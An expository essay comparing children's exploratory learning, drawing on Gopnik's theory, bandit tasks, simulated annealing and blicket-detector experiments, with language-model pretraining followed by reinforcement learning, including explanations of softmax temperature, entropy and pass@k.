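# Exploratory childhood compared with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning

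## Exploration, exploitation and two learning schedules

A learner that gains or loses by its choices has to split its effort between finding out what its options are worth (exploration) and using the best option it has found (exploitation). Some developmental psychologists, most prominently Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that children explore widely while adults look after them, then exploit what they learned when they grow up. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also start with broad learning. They first train a model to predict enormous quantities of varied text, then reward it for answers that score well.

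The resemblance raises the general question of whether a learner that explores broadly before reward narrows its behavior ends up different from one that pursues reward from the start. The evidence comes from experiments in which children and adults play games for points or work out how a machine operates, and from training runs in which researchers change the order of the stages.

### A known lever and an unknown one

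*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) uses the standard example of two levers. One pays out half the time, and the player has never tried the other. Suppose she considers every payout rate for the new lever, from never to always, equally likely. Her best estimate for it is one half, the same as for the known lever, so if she has only one pull left, it makes no difference which lever she chooses.

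With ten pulls left, she does do better by trying the new lever once. If it pays, her estimate for it rises to two thirds, and she can stay with it for the remaining nine pulls. If it fails, her estimate drops to one third and she returns to the known lever. This plan earns 5.75 wins on average, against 5 for never touching the new lever. The gain comes entirely from using the result to choose later pulls, so it depends heavily on how many remain. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give an everyday example: someone who leaves town tomorrow will probably go back to a favourite restaurant, while someone who is staying for a while has more reason to try a new one.

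In most realistic problems nobody can compute the best plan, so people and machines use rules of thumb. Gopnik applies the same trade-off to explanations as well as actions. A learner can make small repairs to the theory she already holds or spend time on unlikely alternatives. Generating and comparing explanations is called hypothesis search, and much of the evidence on children concerns it.

### The softmax rule

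To describe choices that mostly, but not always, favour the better option, researchers commonly use the softmax rule. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, use it to model people aged 5 to 55. If q(x) is the value a learner currently places on option x, the probability of choosing x is

p(x) ∝ exp(q(x)/T)

where T is the temperature. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one computes exp(q(x)/T) for each option and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

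If a learner values two options at 6 and 4 points, then at a high temperature, T = 10, the two terms are exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82 and exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, and the learner picks the better option 55% of the time and the worse one 45%. At a low temperature, T = 0.5, the terms are exp(12) ≈ 162,755 and exp(8) ≈ 2,981, and the split is 98% to 2%. Temperature changes how often the learner picks the option it values less, but not the values themselves. As T grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 50%, and as T shrinks towards zero, it approaches 100%. Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the scale of the values, so T = 10 would be low if the payoffs were in the thousands.

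Researchers cannot observe a person's temperature, so they estimate it by finding the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. According to *Developmental Changes in Learning*, a 2017 review, a high temperature may reflect exploration, or it may reflect noise and poor knowledge of which option is worth more. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, from 2015, argues that in the standard models this parameter cannot separate exploration from noise, and that poor learning looks like exploration. This is a serious difficulty for comparisons of children with adults, because a five-year-old who has forgotten which lever gave a reward will also get a high fitted temperature.

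### Random and directed exploration

Temperature captures random exploration, the variety that comes from noise in choice. A learner can also explore on purpose, by choosing an option because it is uncertain and therefore informative. This is directed exploration, and Giron and colleagues represent it with a bonus inside the value itself:

q(x) = m(x) + β√v(x)

Here m(x) is the reward the learner expects from x, v(x) is the variance of that estimate, and β sets how much the learner values uncertainty. Suppose the 6-point option is familiar, with an uncertainty √v of 0.5, and the 4-point option is nearly untried, with an uncertainty of 3. At β = 0 the values stay at 6 and 4, and a learner with T = 0.5 almost never picks the untried option. At β = 1 the values become 6.5 and 7, and the same learner picks the untried option 73% of the time. A learner with a high T and no uncertainty bonus would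 also pick it often, but because of randomness in its choices rather than how little it knew about the option.

To distinguish information seeking from noise in people's choices, an experiment has to control what they know before they choose. In the Horizon Task, which Wang and Wilson adapted for their study, participants play two slot machines, and instructions dictate the first four plays. In some games they see each machine twice, so they have equal information about both, and choosing the one with the lower average payout so far counts as noise. In other games they see one machine once and the other three times, and choosing the machine seen once counts as seeking information. The participants then have either one free choice or six. On the first free choice, they were both noisier and more drawn to the less familiar machine when they had six choices, which made exploring more valuable.

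This "noise" is the variability that the model doesn't explain, and it may not all be random. Wang and Wilson secretly gave participants the same opening plays twice, minutes apart, to see whether they would make the same choice again. The repeated choices agreed more often than they would have if the variability were pure chance. They estimate that at least 14% of the variability in random exploration was a consistent response to the payouts on display, leaving up to 86% that may be truly random.

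### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token in a large and varied body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the quantity to maximise as the average, over the training texts, of

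Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

that is, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that did come next. Because of the logarithm, raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, and giving almost no probability to something that people do write costs a great deal. The objective therefore favours a model whose spread of guesses matches the spread of the text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a sense of the scale: its largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, about 10 trillion of them synthetic.

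Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. The K2 Team mid-trained that model on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, chosen to provide long documents, reasoning, coding and records of software agents at work. The term has no settled definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, that mixes specialised material with general text.

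Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the model to predict the next token, but the text consists of prompts with example answers, and only the answer tokens count toward the loss. The model learns to reproduce the example answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts instead of fixed text. The model writes answers to a problem, a scoring procedure grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers maximise the average score of the model's answers. The score may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or, in tasks such as mathematics and programming, from a check of correctness (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR) (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends on whether the final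 answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one.

The change of objective has two consequences. First, a plain correctness reward does nothing to protect variety, because a model that always gives the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that can reach the answer by twenty routes. Second, RL can only strengthen answers that the model produces. If the right approach practically never comes up in sampling, RL never rewards it, just as the lever player cannot learn that the untried lever is better without pulling it.

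Recent models are mostly trained in this order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion tokens of mid-training, followed by SFT, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence. The K2 Team, however, trained five specialist versions of their largest model with RL straight after mid-training, merged them, and only then ran SFT. Ettinger and colleagues also released a version that goes directly from the base model to RL, though their mid-training data already contain instructions and worked reasoning of the kind used in SFT. Bansal and colleagues ask whether RL has to come after so much prediction training, or whether developers do it last only out of habit.

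### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over what it might do next. For a single step it is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

summed over the possible next tokens a. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The 55–45 choice above has an entropy of 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options; the 98–2 choice has 0.13. For a whole model, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages this figure over the tokens of the model's own responses to a set of prompts. Low entropy means confidence, which may be misplaced. It can also be a practical nuisance during training. When the K2 Team applied RL on mathematics to a late mid-training version of their smallest model, its entropy collapsed, and they went over to alternating mathematics with coding.

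Language models also have a softmax temperature, which users or researchers can set when they sample answers. Raising it flattens the probabilities only while that setting is in use and doesn't change the model itself. RL changes the underlying scores, so its effects remain when the temperature is reset.

Entropy does not reveal whether any of the varied answers are right. For that researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

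pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula directly in image-labelling experiments, where p is available from the model. If a model solves a problem on 2% of tries, its pass@1 on that problem is 2% and its pass@32 is 48%.

Researchers usually don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the usual method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. This share is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For example, if two of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so the estimated pass@5 is 78%.

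Benchmarks average pass@1 and pass@k over many problems, and these averages can move in opposite directions. On a two-problem test, a model that solves one problem on 30% of tries and the other on 5% has an average pass@1 of 17.5% and an average pass@32 of 90%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% while average pass@32 falls to 50%. Researchers call it sharpening when training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, and expansion when it raises both.

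### The proposed parallel

Gopnik, in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, describes childhood as a protected period of broad, high-temperature search before the demands of goal-directed planning begin. In the proposed parallel, pretraining corresponds to childhood, with wide exposure and no score to pursue, and RL corresponds to an adulthood focused on what earns rewards. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised the idea that a person's first 13 to 18 years, spent learning about the world without having to earn a living, are the human counterpart of pretraining. Sutskever saw some similarities and some big differences. A month earlier, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had told Patel that trained models "collapse" onto a small range of outputs, and that people do the same over their lives. He said children say surprising things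 because they "haven't overfit yet", meaning they have not fitted themselves too closely to what they have seen.

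## Why a learner might search widely first and narrow later

In optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions, narrowing the range of ideas can be part of a good strategy, as long as it happens late. Gopnik bases her theory of childhood on a search method that works this way.

### Simulated annealing

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, took their method from the physics of cooling solids and tried it on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Thirty cities allow more than 4 × 10³⁰ different routes, too many to check one by one. A simple program starts from any route, makes a small random change, such as reversing one stretch, and keeps the change if the route gets shorter. Before long, no small change shortens the route. The program has then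 reached a local optimum, which may be much longer than the best route.

The textbook *Numerical Recipes in Fortran 77* (1992) compares this greedy method with quenching, the sudden cooling of a hot metal, which leaves the atoms in disorder. In annealing, the metal cools slowly, so the atoms have time to line up into the lowest-energy crystal.

Simulated annealing changes one rule. The program still accepts every improvement, but when a change makes the solution worse by an amount d, it accepts that change with probability

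exp(−d/T)

where T is the temperature. For d = 1 this is about 0.61 at T = 2 and 0.007 at T = 0.2. A hot search takes most small steps in the wrong direction, and a cold one takes hardly any.

A high temperature can help a program escape a poor solution. For example, five solutions in a row might have costs of 2, 3, 4, 2 and 0, and a program that can move only to a neighbour might start at the left end. The greedy method stays there, because the only available move raises the cost. To reach the solution with cost 0, an annealing program must first accept two moves that each raise the cost by 1 (d = 1). If it proposes them one after the other, it accepts both 37% of the time at T = 2, but only about once in 22,000 times at T = 0.2.

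The same high temperature makes it hard to stay at the best solution. In the long run, a program that stays at T = 2 is at the cost-0 solution only 2.7 times as often as at its starting point. At T = 0.2 the ratio is about 22,000, but a search that cold would take a very long time to cross the barrier. Starting hot and then cooling gives the program a good chance of crossing early and staying on the far side. The long-run share of time at each solution is proportional to exp(−cost/T), which is the softmax rule with low cost in place of high value.

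Choosing how fast to cool is partly a matter of trial and error. *Numerical Recipes in Fortran 77* suggests starting with a temperature well above the largest increase in cost that a random change normally produces. For N cities, its program tries up to 100N changes at each temperature, moving on early if 10N succeed, and then lowers the temperature by 10%. At that rate, it takes 22 reductions to get from 2 to 0.2. Guaranteeing the best solution requires much slower cooling. MIT's lecture notes *Simulated Annealing* (2015) cite a theorem by Hajek, which covers temperatures that fall as c/log k, where k is the number of steps so far and c is a large enough constant. With c = 2, the temperature reaches 0.2 after about 22,000 steps and 0.1 after about 485 million. Practical programs cool faster, without the guarantee, so a learner that starts broad and narrows too soon can still end up in a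 local optimum.

An annealing program also has two advantages over a living learner. It can calculate exactly how good any solution is, and trying bad solutions does no harm because only the final one counts. A child doesn't know what an action will lead to until she tries it, and she needs to eat while she is still learning.

### Time left to use what one learns

A learner who must try things to find out how good they are has a separate reason to explore early, which is that more time remains to use what it finds. If one lever pays half the time and another pays at an unknown rate, trying the unknown lever once with ten pulls left gains 0.75 wins on average over staying with the known one. With n pulls left the gain is (n − 1)/12, so with a hundred it is 8.25.

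Exploring also usually means giving up some immediate reward. Suppose the known lever wins 60% of the time. Trying the new one now gives up an average of a tenth of a win on that pull, but adds an average of one thirtieth of a win to each later pull. Counting the trial itself, the learner breaks even with four pulls left, does worse by exploring with fewer, and does better with more.

Gopnik adds that beginners know less, so they have more to gain from each observation. A first win on the untried lever lifts its estimated payout to 67%, but after five wins and five losses, another win lifts it only from 50% to 54%.

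Biologists have applied similar reasoning to whole lifetimes. In the framework of *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma*, the optimal investment in learning falls to zero near the end of life, when an animal does better to use what it already knows. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model by English and colleagues in which animals decide how much to forage when predators are around. Early experience of finding food affects their later foraging more than the same experience later in life, because younger animals are less certain how much food there is.

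In a laboratory game that lasts minutes, however, a child and an adult with six choices left have equally long to use what they learn, so the number of choices left gives the child no extra reason to explore. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, players picked apples from more and less familiar options. They favoured the less familiar options when they had more picks to come, and the researchers detected no difference between age groups in the size of this shift. If children do explore more than adults in such games, there must be another cause, perhaps a disposition that evolved because children usually have many years ahead of them.

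### The case for an exploratory childhood

Gopnik begins with how much food and care human children need. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies take at least 15 years. At rest, a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the body's calories, compared with about 20% for an adult's. Human mothers also have babies closer together than their closest primate relatives do, so several children need food at once, and fathers, grandmothers and unrelated helpers share the work. She argues that such a demanding arrangement probably brings some benefit, and suggests that it lets children explore while others provide for them.

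In a honeybee colony, scouts explore and other bees exploit what they find. Humans, in her account, do both at different ages. The child who explores grows into the adult who benefits, which avoids the problem of individuals living off other people's discoveries. Most of the adults who support children while they explore are relatives. Since everyone is a child first, the two stages automatically come in the right order, with exploring before exploiting.

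Searching widely first and narrowing later should help most where conditions vary but are still predictable enough to learn about. Gopnik suggests that a changeable climate, migration and culture created such conditions for early humans. The pattern may extend far beyond humans, since cabbage white butterflies that rely more on learning take longer to develop and have fewer young.

Experiments with other animals give her some support. When researchers presented wild spotted hyenas with a puzzle box, juveniles were less wary and more persistent than adults, and their first attempts were more varied. Young rats will approach a signal that leads to a shock rather than an uninformative one, especially when their mother is present, while adult rats do the opposite. The mother's effect is the strongest evidence because it links risky exploration directly to protection. The hyena result is weaker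 evidence because juveniles are also less experienced, and an adult that has met many useless objects has good reason to ignore another.

Gopnik argues that the brain faces a trade-off between control and plasticity. Early in life it forms many more connections than it will keep. With age it strengthens the ones it uses and prunes others, which makes it more efficient but harder to change. Meanwhile, the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, gains influence over other regions. In one study she cites, older monkeys' brains adapted to a pattern of sounds or touches only when the pattern mattered to their goals, while juveniles' brains adapted regardless.

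Strong control may also limit people's ideas. Adults give a wider range of answers on a test of divergent thinking when researchers interfere with their prefrontal control. This doesn't establish that an immature prefrontal cortex has the same effect in children, or that the extra answers are good. Juvenile humans and other juvenile primates are worse than adults at making useful new tools, although younger children are better than older ones at imagining new uses for an existing tool. Gopnik's explanation is that making a tool also requires choosing among ideas and carrying one out.

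In *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, a column for psychologists, Gopnik describes childhood as evolution's way of "performing simulated annealing". She also notes that some of the most effective computer methods alternate repeatedly between exploring and exploiting. A single shift from one to the other over a lifetime is therefore only one workable schedule. Researchers have to measure whether people follow it, as Giron and colleagues did by fitting models to the choices of people aged 5 to 55.

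### Other reasons for a long childhood

Childhood may be long for reasons that have nothing to do with exploration. A large brain may take many years to build, or evolution may have favoured slow development for some other reason, with a large brain as the result. Gopnik acknowledges both possibilities but doubts them, because the changes in childhood and in thinking had serious disadvantages and happened quickly and together. This is suggestive at most, because a large brain could be useful enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a long childhood that was only a by-product.

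Many anthropologists think children need the time to learn from their elders, since hunting and foraging take years to master. Others connect childhood with cooperation, because a child with many carers has to understand and win over all of them. The argument from time remaining supports these accounts as well as Gopnik's, because a long future makes learning worthwhile whether the learner explores or copies. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* cites a study in which young great tits used social information more readily than older birds, possibly because they knew less or had longer to benefit from it.

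When an adult demonstrates a tool, children often copy even the unnecessary steps, which looks like a very narrow search. Gopnik replies that how much children copy depends on what they know about the tool and whether the adult seems to be teaching them. She suggests that copying a range of people might even widen the options they consider, though she says this needs further study.

Gopnik's trade-off implies that children should beat adults at some kinds of learning. If childhood only provided time to acquire adult skills, children should lag behind adults in nearly everything and slowly catch up. Experiments in which children infer unusual causal rules that adults miss therefore matter more to her case than the evidence about calories or brain growth, which fits all of the accounts.

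An animal can also develop in the reverse order. Chickens hatch with narrow but well-developed abilities, use them competently at once and mature fast, and any broader learning can then adjust those abilities. Gopnik expects this to work well in stable, predictable surroundings, so she doesn't treat broad search first as a rule for all learners. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that networks trained without labels could solve the same object-recognition tasks as newborn chicks. Some of what seems built into a chick might therefore come from rapid learning, which would make the contrast with learners that search widely first less sharp. However, a network's success doesn't show how chicks recognize objects.

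### Three things that may cool

In comparisons of children with machines, "cooling" can mean any of three changes, and each has a different counterpart in a language model.

| What narrows | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of choice | How often someone picks an option they value less | Entropy of the model's next-token probabilities when it samples |
| Breadth of hypothesis search | How different the explanations are that someone considers | Variety of methods among the model's solutions |
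| Size of changes to the learner | How much new experience alters the brain | Learning rate, which scales how far a training step moves the model's internal numbers, its weights |

How much a learner varies its actions, how readily it changes, and how many explanations it considers can change separately. A model that words one proof in ten ways has high entropy but only one solution. A model that no longer trains has a learning rate of zero, yet a user can still sample from it at a high temperature. A person might pull levers haphazardly while holding a single theory of how they work, or test five theories in careful order. The animal findings also concern different properties. The hyenas varied their actions, while the juvenile monkeys' brains changed more readily. Neither result shows how many explanations an animal considered.

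Some developers apply annealing to randomness literally. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes RL in which the model samples its practice answers at a higher temperature in the early steps and a lower one later. The whole shift from wide to narrow search then happens within RL, so it doesn't require a separate exploratory stage like childhood.

A learner can get variety by seeking out novelty as well as by acting more randomly. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compared random sampling with a method that uses the model's internal representations to look for novel answers. The second method, which is closer to directed exploration than to sampling at a high temperature, did better for most combinations of model and task.

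*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) cites Gopnik's work in describing how children alternate between new and familiar forms of language, but acknowledges that this balance is difficult to express as a reward function. For one reward, the researchers measured how closely a small model's reply resembled a single reply from a larger teacher model, which is a poor way to encourage exploration.

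Plasticity is only analogous to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a training run but can raise it again at any time, while a brain has no comparable setting that restores pruned connections.

### What pretraining might correspond to

Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, compare infancy with pretraining. A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain once and then adapt to many tasks. Cusack and colleagues dispute the usual explanation for infants' helplessness, that birth comes early, while the brain is still immature. In a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species, human birth falls relatively late in the sequence. Brain scans of newborns also show networks that already resemble those of adults.

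One proposal is that infants spend the helpless period finding patterns in what they see, hear and feel, and only later connect those patterns to actions. Evidence that this order can help comes partly from simulated bodies. A network that learns to walk purely from rewards needs complete retraining before it can do another task. A network that first watches without acting, then trains with rewards, adapts more easily.

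This argument is about building good representations, so it doesn't depend on infants searching at a high temperature. It also covers only about the first year of life, whereas Gopnik wants to explain 15 years or more. Cusack and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that macaques appear to have visual representations similar to those of humans after a much shorter helpless period. A more recent brain-imaging study, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, found that the visual cortex already distinguishes categories of objects at two months. This fits early learning by observation, but structure present at birth could also contribute.

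Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, reject the idea that infants pass through a stage without action. They write that within weeks of birth, infants learn from rewards and cry in ways that bring a carer. Between two and five months, infants start making sounds specifically to get a response, and the responses help them develop speech sounds. By three months, their own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do.

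Zettersten and colleagues also point out that children who walk earlier tend to talk earlier, although under the two-stage theory a shorter passive stage should leave them worse prepared. That correlation is weak evidence against the theory, because some children may develop faster in general. Infants' early learning from rewards is a more serious problem. A milder version of the theory could still be true, in which infants learn a great deal by observation while they also act.

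Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that pretraining is "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that prepares a zebra, before birth, to run minutes after it is born. Patel objected that evolution provides a way of learning, while pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, and that the knowledge may hold models back.

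Pretraining has been compared to the evolution of a species, a baby's first year and, in Patel's conversation with Sutskever, a whole upbringing. Because the analogy is so flexible, researchers can use it to come up with experiments but not to predict their results.

### Where the parallel breaks down

The largest mismatch between childhood and pretraining is that a model in pretraining never chooses what to read, and its guesses don't affect which text comes next. If exploration means trying options to gain information, pretraining contains none and is closer to reading the notebooks of people who explored. A language model first tries out its own answers and gets feedback on them in RL, so on this strict definition exploration begins at the stage the analogy compares to adulthood.

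Childhood also differs from pretraining in that infants seek food, comfort and attention from the beginning, while plain next-token training uses no reward. The comparison between adulthood and reinforcement learning is just as uncertain. Karpathy told Patel that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and very little for solving problems. If he is right, reinforcement learning trains models through a process that adults rarely use when they think.

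The variety in a pretrained model's outputs also has a different source from the variety in a child's ideas. The model can continue a rice recipe in many ways because many authors have written about rice, each perhaps with one firm opinion, whereas a child who offers five explanations for a broken toy has produced them herself. Annealing also differs from pretraining, because its search is broad before it has found anything out. The nearest equivalent in a language model is an untrained network, which gives almost equal probability to every token and produces gibberish. Pretraining greatly reduces that entropy, and the variety that remains is learned, so it doesn't serve the same function as high temperature in annealing.

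Pretraining may help RL by giving the learner a good starting point. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) defines coverage as the extent to which a pretrained model's possible answers already include nearly the best ones, and presents an algorithm that explores efficiently when coverage is sufficient. Good coverage spares the learner much of the search, whereas annealing, which means searching widely first and narrowing later, helps a learner escape a bad starting point.

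Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby hears about a million words a month. The K2 Team pretrained its model on 15.1 trillion tokens. Counting each token as a word, that is more than a million times what a baby would hear in its first year. Patel contrasted young children, who forget almost everything that happens to them but pick up languages easily, with models, which can recite whole passages but are slower to grasp abstract ideas.

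Childhood and pretraining are more alike in how they protect the learner from consequences. During pretraining, a model's wrong guesses lead only to corrections, and developers pay for the computing as parents pay for food. But a child needs protection because exploring can hurt her, a danger that a program predicting fixed text doesn't face.

A model can also keep exploring after its training ends. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with a few objects and no assigned task. The researchers encouraged exploration by describing the agent in its starting files as curious and easily bored. The agents built towers, laid out patterns and ran experiments on the island's physics. Afterwards, they generally did better on four measurable tasks than agents without that experience.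 They had learned by writing notes. Deleting the notes on a technique lowered performance on the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief improved performance.

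## Experiments in which children learn rules that adults miss

To test whether children are better than adults at some kinds of learning, psychologists have used a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right blocks on it. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) told preschoolers and university students that some blocks were "blickets", which had "blicketness" inside them but looked no different from the rest. The participants had to use the box's responses to work out which blocks were blickets.

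### A machine that needs two blocks

Each participant first watched a training demonstration with three blocks, A, B and C. In one version, A and C each set off the machine alone, which teaches a single-block rule, under which any blicket is enough. In the other, the machine lit up only when A and C were on it together, which teaches a combination rule, under which the machine needs two blickets.

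Everyone then saw the same test with new blocks, D, E and F. D failed alone three times, E failed alone once, and D and F together worked twice. Under the single-block rule, F is the blicket and D isn't. Under the combination rule, D and F are both blickets, and E may or may not be one, because any block would fail alone. Whether someone calls D a blicket therefore shows which rule they learned in training.

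The first experiment had 32 children and about 140 students. After the combination training, 63% of the children called D a blicket on their first round, compared with 22% of the students. After the single-block training, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

This result might only mean that children say yes more readily, use the word "blicket" more loosely, or favour blocks that were present when the machine lit up. The researchers tried to rule out these explanations in a second experiment with 74 children and 82 students. They changed the test events so that D and E were each on the machine for as many successes as failures, and they asked participants to choose blocks to turn the machine on. After the combination training, 92% of the children and 25% of the students called D a blicket.

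The children also called E a blicket 68% of the time, so some of their yes answers may have come from a general tendency to say yes. Their choices of blocks to put on the machine are better evidence. After the combination training, 21 of 25 children used more than one block, while 18 of 28 students used only one. After the single-block training, no child used more than one, so the children weren't just copying what they had seen work. A child who copied would have used D and F together after either kind of training, because nobody ever saw F on the machine alone.

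Adults' strong expectations do not seem to be limited to electrical gadgets. In a third experiment, 27 students learned about flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, with the same pattern of evidence for a combination rule. None of them said that the flower in D's place was one of the sneeze-causing kind.

### The same task at other ages and in Peru

In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) gave the task to 266 people aged 6 to 14 and combined the results with those of the preschoolers and university students from the second experiment. After the combination training, the share who called D a blicket was 92% among the preschoolers, 56% at ages 6 to 7, 60% at 9 to 11, 28% at 12 to 14 and 25% among adults.

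The overall decline from preschool to adulthood is much clearer than its shape. Gopnik and colleagues see two drops, one around school entry and one around adolescence, and argue that a steady build-up of knowledge wouldn't produce such steps. The evidence for steps is thin, though. With about 30 people in each group, a figure of 56% could easily be off by ten points, so the real decline could be gradual. The second drop also depends on the question about the word "blicket". When participants chose blocks to start the machine, adolescents didn't differ significantly from the younger schoolchildren.

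Most of these children came from museums or university-linked preschools. Wente (2017) reports a version of the experiment with 435 participants, including low-income 4- and 5-year-olds and adults in Peru, and low-income children in Head Start, a preschool programme in the United States. Children in every group learned abstract causal rules from the evidence. The Peruvian children and adults generally performed like middle-class Americans of the same age, while the low-income American children differed in some ways. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that stressful or poor surroundings may make children less flexible, but low income alone can't explain the American result, since the Peruvian children also came from low-income families.

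### Flexibility about people returns in adolescence

A second experiment by Gopnik and colleagues applies the same logic to people's behaviour. Participants heard about two dolls that either played or refused to play on two risky toys. If both dolls will use the trampoline and neither will use the other toy, the toys explain the behaviour better than the dolls' characters do. Adults in Western countries tend to explain actions by character even when the situation explains them better, so for them the situation is the unlikely hypothesis. The researchers counted how many of each participant's explanations cited the situation, giving a score from 0 to 2.

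Without any useful evidence, 4-year-olds averaged 0.93, 12- to 14-year-olds 0.24 and adults 0.38, so the adolescents started with at least as strong a preference for character as the adults. But when the evidence pointed to the situation, the adolescents cited the situation more often than adults or 6-year-olds did, though not significantly more often than 9- to 11-year-olds. The adolescents changed their answers in response to the evidence more than any other age group did.

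This fits poorly with a theory in which search narrows steadily from birth. Gopnik and colleagues propose that adolescence is an extra round of annealing for social learning, when people work out new ways of living with their peers. That would fit annealing algorithms that reheat several times, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a rise in flexibility at any age could count as another round. A simpler possibility is that adolescents pay closer attention to stories about who dared to do what.

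### A flatter prior or a hotter search

*When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) offers two explanations for the children's success. One is that people become less open to new ideas as their knowledge grows. The other is that young minds are inherently more flexible and exploratory, which makes them somewhat less efficient.

The first explanation needs only Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior (how likely it seemed beforehand) by how well it predicts the evidence. Suppose a student initially considers the single-block rule 100 times as likely as the combination rule, and the training events are 20 times as likely under the combination rule. She still favours the single-block rule by 5 to 1, giving the combination rule a probability of 17%. A child who initially favours the single-block rule by only 2 to 1 ends up favouring the combination rule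 by 10 to 1, giving it a probability of 91%. Both reason in the same way from the same evidence, and the child does better only because she has less experience of machines and so a weaker initial preference for the single-block rule. A prior like the child's, which spreads belief more evenly, is called flat.

Lucas and colleagues estimated what the priors would have to be to produce the answers they recorded. In their model, the chance that the machine lights up with n blickets on it is

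P(lights up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(n − b)))

where b is roughly how many blickets the machine needs and g is how reliably it responds. With g = 10 and b = 0.5, one blicket works 99% of the time. With b = 1.5, one blicket almost never works and two work 99% of the time. The adult answers fitted a prior for b with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, and the children's a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9. On these figures, adults would give a probability of about 1% to a machine that one blicket usually fails to start, and children about 40%. So the children's fitted prior is much more spread out than the adults', but it also has a different centre.

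The second explanation is that children search among hypotheses at a higher temperature. Lucas and colleagues describe a version that uses simulated annealing and scores each hypothesis by multiplying its prior by its fit to the evidence. A high temperature shrinks the ratio between two hypotheses' scores. They say that in tasks like theirs, a higher temperature predicts virtually the same answers as a flatter prior, and that they can't tell the two apart from their results.

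The two explanations differ in that a higher temperature weakens the influence of the evidence as well as the prior. At T = 2, the student's odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the single-block rule become √5 to 1, or about 2.2 to 1, which raises the probability of the combination rule from 17% to 31%. With two hypotheses, raising the temperature further can only bring that probability closer to 50%, whereas 92% of the preschoolers called D a blicket. Temperature alone could explain that result only if the training favoured the combination rule even given an adult's prior, and adults missed the rule because their lower-temperature search never reached it. That could be true, since a low-temperature search easily gets stuck, but it is a more specific claim than saying that children are open-minded.

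An experiment could distinguish a flat prior from a high temperature by tracking how beliefs change. A learner with a flat prior should shift quickly towards a rule that the evidence supports, then stay with it. A learner with a high temperature should respond less to each observation and abandon good rules more often. In the blicket experiments, participants answered only once or twice, so nobody could see whether they wavered.

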